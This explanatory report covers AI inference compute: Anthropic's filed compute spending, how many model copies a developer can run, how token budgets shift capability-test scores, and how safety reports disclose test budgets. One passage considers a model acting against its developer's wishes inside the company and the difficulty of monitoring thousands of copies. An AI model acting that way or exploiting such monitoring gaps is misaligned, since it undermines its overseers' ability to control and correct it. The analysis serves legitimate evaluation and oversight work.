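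*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) divides the spending for the first half of 2026 by purpose. Two of the four rows below are Anthropic's figures, and the other two are estimates by Tom's Hardware.

| January to June 2026 | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $8.95 billion | Filed by Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $2.38 billion | Filed by Anthropic |
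| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | Estimated by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Estimated by Tom's Hardware |

The last row is the first row minus the second and third. It comes to 66% of the total, compared with at most 27% for paying customers. The 66% is a minimum partly because the accounting category "cost of revenue" can include expenses other than compute. If it does, customers used less compute than the table shows, and the remainder is larger.

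Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the same filed total of $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Over that year, by Tom's Hardware's figures, spending on customers grew about 2.3 times and the remainder about fivefold. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, as Tom's Hardware points out, does not disclose how it decides the split. If the same chips serve customers in the afternoon and train a model at night, the amount charged to each depends on how Anthropic divides the bill, so the difference in growth does not establish that Anthropic chose to favour research over customers.

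The remainder also combines final training runs, experiments, safety tests and the work Claude does for Anthropic's own staff, which matter in different ways for safety. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute spending at three other companies. If Anthropic's share was similar, its final runs took roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion of the $5.93 billion, spread over several models. This range is a guess that the accounts cannot confirm.

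Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports one sign of heavy internal use: Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. This figure counts pieces of code, not tokens or operations. A change that a model writes on the first attempt and a change that takes it 50 attempts would each count as one contribution.

Spending became an even worse measure of compute in the third quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for July to September, more than in the previous six months. Of this, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the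 company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts.

Anthropic did not say how much more the short-term compute cost. If it cost twice as much per operation, the $5.0 billion bought what $2.5 billion would have bought under a long contract. The quarter's $9.9 billion would then have bought as much compute as about $7.4 billion at the long-contract price, and a reader who assumed that price for all of the spending would overestimate the amount of computation by about a third.

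The largest number in the filing is for future spending. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months of the end of September, and about half the total before the end of 2030. In an earlier announcement of a deal with Amazon, Anthropic said it would have up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity "to train and run Claude", but again did not say how much was for training and how much for inference.

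These accounts are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Both companies' models are also available through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which run them on their own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that it is debatable whether that compute belongs to the developer, which earns money from it but may be unable to move it to research. Anthropic records all the revenue from these sales and pays for the capacity, while OpenAI accounts for them differently. Two companies with the same number of users could therefore report different inference costs.

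OpenAI has disclosed the total electric power of its data centres. Epoch AI converted this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. At 35% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP a day, more than the entire training run of Llama 3.1 405B. This measures the capacity of all OpenAI's chips and does not show how much went to training, customers or staff. Epoch AI was less certain about Anthropic's total.

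### How many copies can run at once

Training produces a single set of parameters, which a developer can load onto as many chips as it has to run many copies of the model at the same time. Inference compute determines how many copies can run and for how long, so a developer's total inference compute matters for safety even if every training figure is public.

By DeepSeek's figures, its service generated 168 billion tokens in a day, or about 1.9 million a second. Each user received about 20 to 22 tokens a second, so the service was generating roughly 90,000 answers at once, or about 50 per chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of the same type. At the same number of answers per chip, those chips could run about 100,000 copies of the model as soon as training ended.

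That number would be lower for an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself using tools such as a web browser. An agent keeps far more text in its context than a typical chat does, and this uses more memory, so fewer copies fit on each chip. Larger models also need more operations per token. But while an agent waits for a program to finish, its chips can run other copies. The estimate of 100,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even 10,000 copies would outnumber the staff of most AI companies. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026.

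Developers can use the same compute to run 10,000 copies of a model for an hour or 100 copies for 100 hours, or to let a smaller number reason longer about each step. Extra copies help little when each step depends on the result of the last. They are more useful for work that can be divided very easily, such as searching a large body of software for security flaws.

Two of the dangers that safety reports discuss depend on these numbers. One is that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. In its amended filing, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A model able to do a researcher's work would have a modest effect if the company could spare compute for 50 copies, but a very large one if it could run 50,000. The other danger is that a model might act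 against its developer's wishes while working inside the company. Supervision gets harder as the number of copies grows. A person reads about five tokens a second, so checking the output of 10,000 copies, each writing 21 tokens a second, would take over 40,000 people reading around the clock. In practice, other models have to do most of the checking, which also takes inference compute.

The bound applies only to copies on the developer's own chips, so it gives no protection if someone steals the parameters, and the developer's compute hardly matters for a downloadable model. The bound also loosens over time, because better methods let the same chips do more work.

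A company's internal inference compute shows how much work its models are doing for it now, while its total inference compute shows how much they could do for it if the company changed its priorities. That change can happen quickly when all the chips belong to one shared pool. A company that normally keeps 5% of its inference compute for its own staff could run 20 times as many copies of its models internally on the same chips if it stopped serving customers.

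## How inference compute changes the results of capability tests

A company with spare inference compute can run more copies of a model or let one copy work longer on a task. Evaluators have to set a limit on how long a model can work, and a run that reaches the limit without an answer usually counts as a failure, even if the model was close to solving the task.

### Ways of spending a test budget

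A model can use a larger budget to reason for longer before it answers. An agent can also take more steps with tools, such as running a command, reading the output, correcting a mistake and trying something else. Researchers call this serial compute because each step builds on the last. Long runs eventually fill the model's context, so evaluators often use compaction, which replaces the early part of the record with the model's own summary.

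Evaluators can also split the budget across several separate attempts, which is called parallel compute. They then have to choose among the attempts, which can use part of the budget. If the attempts are programs, running each one on a few examples takes very little compute, but asking a model to read and judge every attempt can take as much as another attempt.

The best way to use inference compute can depend on how much is available. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways of using it on 15 hard programming tasks, all with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

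| Method | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 60% | 73% |
| Separate attempts | 80% | 78% |
| One agent revising its program after feedback | 58% | 93% |
| One agent proposing and another reviewing | 62% | 91% |

Separate attempts scored highest on the small budget but well below the two feedback methods on the larger one. A single task changes a score by almost 7 points, so the small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

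More compute can also make results worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned longer about problems with distracting details. OpenAI's o-series models stayed almost perfect on the same problems however long they reasoned.

### What pass@1, pass@k and majority voting measure

The chance that a single attempt succeeds is called pass@1, and the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

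pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a pass@10 of about 65%, which is the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. Majority voting instead submits the most common answer among the attempts.

These measures can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other wrong answers the other 20%. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is 97%. A majority vote over 100 attempts would be right only about 1% of the time, because the most common wrong answer would nearly always get more votes than the right one.

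Pass@1 is the relevant number for someone who will act on the first answer. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again, so pass@k better indicates what they could do with the model, unless a failed attempt alerts the defenders. Majority voting suits someone who can ask many times but can't check the answers.

Readers can't calculate a model's pass@k on a benchmark from its average pass@1 alone. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is about 65%. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, both scores are 10%.

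A high pass@k is only useful if the right attempt can be found. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split final accuracy into the chance that at least one attempt is right and the chance of submitting a right one when there is one. They had five low-cost models write three programs for each of 100 problems. When each model judged its own programs, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Choosing instead the one of the three programs that passed the most public examples would have made 453 correct. Much of the difference came from runs in which the model returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have added 61 correct submissions at no extra cost.

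OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b scored from 69% to 97% on the same 100 problems, depending only on how Yang and colleagues ran the test. It solved 91% in one attempt and 97% with two attempts and the public examples, but only 69% with three attempts and itself as judge, partly because some runs never finished. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more expensive Anthropic model, solved 93% in one attempt, two points more than gpt-oss-120b, but that difference is too small to mean much on 100 problems.

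Adding attempts helps most when there is a reliable way to check them. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, cites earlier research in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased roughly 10,000-fold. The share solved by majority voting, which selects the most common answer, levelled off after several hundred attempts.

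### Why a score can be a lower bound

A capability curve plots the result of a test against the test budget. Evaluators can draw one without repeating the test at every budget by setting a single high token limit, recording how many tokens each run used before it first succeeded, and counting the runs that succeeded within each smaller budget.

Suppose an agent tries a task five times, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. One run succeeds after 800,000 tokens, another after 3 million and another after 20 million, while the other two fail. The agent's score is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. An evaluator who stopped each run at 10 million would have counted the run that needed 20 million as a failure.

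If the curve is still rising when the test stops, some of the failed runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents were still improving their solutions between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, although each tenfold increase eventually brought a smaller gain. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, but only for that set-up, since better tools or a different way of dividing the budget could raise the score.

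A curve drawn this way can't fall, because a run that reaches a right answer still gets credit if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. The curve may also misstate the score at small budgets. METR points out that people and agents plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, so the start of a long run may not resemble a run the agent planned to keep short. Evaluators differ on whether to tell the agent its limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, hid its cost and token limits from the agents, while *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) let its agents check how many tokens they had left.

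### The UK AI Security Institute's experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security firm Irregular to study how larger token budgets affect performance on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore raised the success rate about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but took 25 times as many additional tokens. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely.

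The result was new because earlier models had made little use of large token budgets. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), most models' performance levelled off far below their token limits.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models across seven benchmarks. Six models took the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, ten took AISI's short hacking tasks, and five took The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. Each model ran each task five times, and on the five non-cyber benchmarks it did this both with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run.

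The table compares the limits with the largest budgets that other evaluators typically use. The gain is the average improvement between the two, measured in percentage points except for HealthBench, which uses its own scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget, tokens | Limit in the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
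| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100 million | – |

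AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 post about this research, gives larger numbers. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens (5 million for Humanity's Last Exam) improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks. The post does not specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points, and neither figure appears in the paper.

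The paper's percentage gains are probably relative increases rather than percentage points. From a starting score of 50%, a relative gain of 25% leads to 62.5%, while a gain of 25 points leads to 75%. FrontierMath's average rose by 11.7 points to 62.5%, so it started at 50.8%, and the relative gain was 23%. The software gains can't be checked the same way, because the paper measures them from much larger starting budgets.

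On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. The plateau also calls for caution because the researchers stopped a run when the model gave three or more equivalent answers in a row. This rule ended nearly every HealthBench run, and at most 0.5% used up their tokens. The models ran out of new answers long before they reached 10 million tokens, so the experiment hardly tested what that many tokens could achieve.

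Separate attempts appeared to help much more on HealthBench. When the same total budget was split across ten runs, at least one answer passed a set score on 78% of tasks, up from 50%. Part of this gain probably comes from grading errors. Another language model graded the answers, and in a check it scored 17% of them at least 0.2 higher (full marks are 1) than two stronger models did. Pass@10 takes the best of ten results, so it favours answers that the grader overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because the grader was too harsh about as often, but this reasoning applies to average scores.

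Separate attempts also raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam, from 42% to 61%, and the grader for that test rarely accepted a wrong answer. On FrontierMath, the average gain was under 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

In general, newer models gained more from large budgets because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. Testing with a fixed budget can therefore understate progress from one generation to the next. AISI measured this using a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models on AISI's short hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

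AISI had previously estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months. For models from the past year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9, though this is only approximate because the two figures cover different periods.

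A low limit still has advantages. AISI deliberately used a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, while acknowledging that this understates what the best models can do. According to an AISI statement that METR quotes, success rates without the limit were too high to calculate time horizons. This suggests that the 14-hour estimate is close to the longest time horizon these tasks can measure.

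AISI marked two of its results as forthcoming, so outsiders could not yet check them. The first is that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The second is that the number of tokens an agent needs follows a power law in the time a human would take, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions, but that increase seems too large for the stated exponent. With an exponent of at most 1, a task 60 times as long would need at most 60 times as many tokens, which would turn thousands into hundreds of thousands. AISI may have meant the exponent for predicting human time from tokens instead.

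AISI also promised a paper on why the curves have the shape they do. That paper is probably *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues. They found that a model tends to solve any given task within a fairly narrow range of token counts. The overall curve is smooth because different tasks need different numbers of tokens, so each increase in budget lets the model solve a few more. They could tell successive generations of models apart from only 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens, while the full test took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But short runs cannot fully replace long ones, because it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve.

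### When two models change places

In a hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in inference budget raises Model A's score by 5 points and Model B's by 15.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 30% |
| 10 million | 45% | 45% |
| 100 million | 50% | 60% |

Model A is ahead below 10 million tokens and Model B is ahead above it. If A's developer tested at 100 million tokens and B's developer at 1 million, their safety reports would show scores of 50% for A and 30% for B. A reader would conclude that A was far better at the task, although B scores 10 points higher when both have 100 million tokens. The token budget could also affect whether a model passes a danger threshold. If a developer required stronger safeguards for models that scored at least 50%, Model B would need them if it was tested at 100 million tokens but not at 1 million.

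The ranking of real models can also change with the token limit. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On school mathematics problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B led OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, gpt-oss-20b reached 92%, and no other model scored above 81%.

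Some of these reversals depend on how evaluators treat unfinished answers. On harder mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b came first when unfinished answers counted as failures, but Qwen-3 32B came first on the problems that all four models finished. Both rankings are reasonable: the first measures whether a model can answer within the limit, and the second measures how good its answers are when it finishes. The study shows that rankings can reverse, but its largest budget was about 1/12,000 of AISI's 50 million tokens, so it doesn't show how often they reverse in tests of dangerous capabilities.

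### Tokens, dollars and FLOP

Evaluators usually state a test budget in tokens, which a reader can convert at the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a budget of 50 million tokens,

2 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^7) = 10^19 FLOP.

Running such a model five times on each of AISI's 71 short hacking tasks would take at most 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

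For most agent runs, the formula gives an upper limit on compute, excluding attention, because much of the token budget is text the model has already processed. An agent resends its record to the model at every step, so input tokens accumulate quickly. In *Workerville* (2026), a study of how AI agents behave in a workplace, GPT-5.2 took in 259.5 million tokens and wrote only 6.8 million. Companies that serve models often cache earlier results instead of recalculating them. If 90% of the 50 million tokens came from a cache, the run would take about 10^18 FLOP instead of 10^19. *Workerville* could not report comparable costs for its models because not all the companies disclosed how much of the input was cached. *Agent in a Bottle* counts an output token as two new input tokens, and a cached token as a tenth of a new input token, to adjust for these differences.

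Which of two models scores higher can also depend on whether they are given equal tokens, equal dollars or equal FLOP. Suppose Model A has 100 billion active parameters and costs an average of $4 per million tokens, while Model B has 20 billion and costs $2. In the table, Model A gets 5 million tokens, and Model B gets the same budget measured in tokens, dollars or FLOP. The scores come from the same curves as before and assume no caching.

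| | Tokens | Cost | FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 million | $20 | 10^18 | 43.5% |
| Model B, equal tokens | 5 million | $10 | 2 × 10^17 | 40.5% |
| Model B, equal dollars | 10 million | $20 | 4 × 10^17 | 45% |
| Model B, equal FLOP | 25 million | $50 | 10^18 | 51% |

Model A does better at equal tokens but worse at equal dollars and equal FLOP. Equal dollars is the natural comparison for estimating what a criminal with a limited budget could do. Equal FLOP is more useful for comparing testing with training, or for estimating what a company could do with its own chips, though outsiders can rarely calculate it for closed models. Equal tokens is the easiest to enforce, but it counts a token from a huge model the same as one from a small model.

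Prices are an unreliable measure of computation. Yang and colleagues paid $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and about $0.62 for gpt-oss-120b, so $10 would buy half a million tokens from Claude and 16 million from gpt-oss-120b. Part of that gap may be profit margin. DeepSeek charged about half as much for its V4.1 Flash model at off-peak times, although the same run would use the same number of FLOP.

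The price per token is also a poor measure of what it costs to complete a task. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where language models controlled robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of three models but cost $93.3 per success, compared with $18.9 and $11.2 for the others. Longer reasoning can even save money. With more reasoning, GPT-6 Astra wrote more tokens at each step, but its average cost per robot task fell from $11.8 to $10.0.

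Cost also affects whether one long run is better than several short ones. Suppose a short attempt costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time, while a long agent run costs $5 and succeeds 60% of the time. Five short attempts cost the same as the long run and have a 67% chance of at least one success. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) derives a rule for this choice and finds that, at equal cost, the chance of success approached 100% more slowly for an agent than for repeated attempts. The rule assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt, and it doesn't help with a task like The Last Ones, which no model in AISI's tests completed with fewer than 30 million tokens.

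## What safety reports say about test budgets

A larger test budget can raise a score or reverse the ranking of two models, so readers need to know the budget. A full account would give the tokens, turns or time allowed per attempt, the number of attempts, the tools, the cost, and the reasoning setting, which on many models controls how long the model reasons before answering. Evaluators treat most of these as part of *elicitation*, the effort to bring out everything a model can do with good instructions, suitable tools and enough compute. In 2025, even the most detailed safety reports described elicitation only partly.

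### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological abilities. The team came from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute GovAI, Stanford University and elsewhere, and consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. It leaves out red-teaming and trials of how much a model helps people, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to tests of hacking and AI research abilities.

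Five of the 28 questions in STREAM's summary checklist bear on the test budget. They ask for the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail", the number of runs and any results under other test conditions. Results at other budgets would show how capability changes with budget. The checklist has no separate question about tokens, time or money, so these have to come under elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues cite some proposals that address budgets more directly, including a checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues that covers compute budgets and the "Audit Cards" of Staufer and colleagues, which cover an evaluator's resource constraints.

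The standard grades only how developers report their tests. A developer could allow a model just 500 tokens per question and still get credit for reporting that limit. The test would be weak, but readers could see that the low limit was the reason.

Some details of a biology test could help a criminal, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show those details to an independent body such as AISI and publish a statement from that body. A token limit or a number of attempts is hardly dangerous, so this exception gives developers little reason to leave out the test budget.

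### What three reports from spring 2025 contained

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests independently, and all three researchers settled disagreements together before inviting the companies to object. All three reports predate STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it.

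None of the reports gave full details of elicitation, one of seven criteria, out of 23, that no report met. Each of the other 16 was met at least partially by at least one report, so the developers could have improved their reports a lot by copying one another. For its best-reported test, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Reporting across the industry was probably worse, because Reed and colleagues chose comparatively detailed reports and some companies had published none for their flagship models.

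One of their examples is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI ran it as multiple choice with one right answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, when the format was probably too easy to show the difference. OpenAI was not concealing anything, since it stated the format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. A low token limit can hide progress in the same way, and a reader who does not know the limit has no reason to suspect it.

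When evaluators compare a model with people, the people have a budget too, such as the time allowed per question. STREAM calls for reports to state how the human experts were recruited and how evaluators drew out their best performance. If experts had 30 minutes per question and the model had unlimited attempts, "better than experts" would mean something quite different from the same result under equal limits.

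### Budgets in the reports of 2026

The table lists tests from 2026 in the three areas developers watch most closely. A dash means the detail was not published with the result.

| Model and test | Area | Limit on each attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, expert exercise | Biology | 16 hours | 16 participants in each of two scenarios |
| Claude models, ExploitBench | Hacking | 300 turns | 3 in each of two variants |
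| Claude Mythos Preview, CyberGym | Hacking | – | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox 147 | Hacking | – | 5 per type of crash |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, ExploitGym | Hacking | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, month-long research tasks | AI research | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, frontier safety tests | All three | – | – |

Most of these rows come from outside writers' summaries of the developers' documents. *Section 3*, by hugobowne, covers Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* covers Mythos 5.2, and his *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* covers Gemini 3.1 Pro. The summaries may have left out details, so some dashes in the table may mark information that the developers did disclose. The two limits in the table use different units, and neither is in tokens or dollars.

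The biology exercise limited how long people could work. Teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are a sensible measure of how useful people found the model in a fixed time, but a time limit does not fix the amount of inference. At 21 tokens a second, about the speed of DeepSeek's service in early 2025, one session could produce 1.2 million tokens in 16 hours, and five running at once could produce 6 million.

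The limit also allows more output as models get faster. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that the new models generate output up to 30% faster than the 5.1 versions and that an optional fast mode increases speed by up to 2.5 times. If two models do equally good work per token, the faster one will look more capable under a 16-hour limit. That may be appropriate for estimating danger, since a criminal also benefits from speed, but it doesn't show that the model reasons better.

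Automated biology tests raise the opposite worry, that evaluators got too little out of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, the reviewers suspect weak elicitation in one of the automated tests but find it "difficult to be certain without more information". They also note that the conclusion rests mostly on human testers, possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. For tests like these, the number of experts and the hours they worked are part of the budget, because another expert might have found a better way to use the model.

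Hacking tests are easier to report because a program can check whether an attack worked. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model reproduces known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, both at pass@1, which gives no credit for repeated tries. The Firefox test had 50 types of crash and five trials of each. It matters whether a developer reports the success rate over all 250 trials or the share of crash types that the model exploited at least once, because the two could differ greatly.

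Mowshowitz found that Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro only briefly summarized the tests for dangerous capabilities. For example, Google reported gains in machine-learning research over Gemini 3 Pro but judged the new model too inconsistent to count as dangerous. Repeated attempts can make up for inconsistency, so whether that judgment is reassuring depends on how many attempts Google allowed.

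Danger thresholds can be just as vague. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The description doesn't specify an inference budget. This hardly matters for a model that has clearly passed the threshold, but if a model passed at $10,000 per target and failed at $100, OpenAI would need a rule about which budget counts.

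### A well-reported test and a poorly reported one

Anthropic's account of ExploitBench is one of the better descriptions of a test budget. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic writes that "All models run on an identical ExploitBench harness with a 300 turn budget". A harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. In one variant, the harness also warned models near the limit to finish, and encouraged models that stopped early to continue. Anthropic ran three trials of each variant and gave the results and transcripts for its Claude models to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

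The models had the same tools and the same number of turns, and a model's habit of giving up early should matter less in the second variant, so the comparison between models is fairly sound. The cost of an attempt is harder to work out because a turn can be any length. If the record that the agent resends at every turn grew steadily to 20,000 tokens over 300 turns, the model would process about 3 million input tokens. If it grew to 200,000, the total would be about 30 million. At Mythos 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, the input would cost $24 or $240, before any discount for cached text.

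According to METR's findings on Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz quotes them from Anthropic's system card, the model "solves a clear majority of an internal benchmark of research tasks", each representing about a month of academic work. This implies a score above 50%, but the statement doesn't give the score, the number of tasks or the number of attempts. It would fit a model that solves 60% of tasks on the first try, but also one that has a 20% chance on each try and gets four tries, since 1 − 0.8^4 is 59%. The first model might be able to do a researcher's work with little supervision, while the second would need someone to recognise which attempts had succeeded, about one in five.

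To assess AI research capabilities, Anthropic also looks at the pace of development across the company. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of that pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times for a more advanced internal model, and the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This kind of measure also has a hidden budget, the inference compute that Anthropic gives its own staff.

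### Gemini 3 Deep Think

A company can change a model's inference budget after testing it, as Google's Deep Think shows. Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model reasons for longer about each question. Google published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for an earlier version. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers were getting access to the new Deep Think before subscribers. In early 2026, it released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think without a model card or any safety results.

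The upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think looked large. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*, lists a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose from 37.5% to 48.4%. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, asked whether he had missed the system card and warned that companies had a bad incentive if those that disclosed nothing escaped criticism. According to Mowshowitz, Google corrected its first statement, then said that the upgrade did not trigger its safety framework's requirements but that it had done extra tests and would publish them soon.

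OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought the critics had missed the larger problem. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that a model's intelligence now depends on inference compute, and that anyone willing to build a system that used even more of it could already go well beyond Deep Think. Companies wrote most of their safety frameworks around 2023, before long reasoning worked well, so the frameworks treat a model as having one level of capability. Yet on the hardest tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did far better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. Brown proposed asking in advance what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of inference and a very good harness. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, releasing Deep Think would have changed little for safety, except that casual users could get a good harness more easily.

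Brown made the case more generally in a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026). He proposed that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute, and that companies update their safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large budgets. *The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the same conference, proposes a rule requiring providers to declare the most reasoning a customer can request in one call and to run their dangerous-capability tests at that level. But an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges, so the total can far exceed the limit on a single call.

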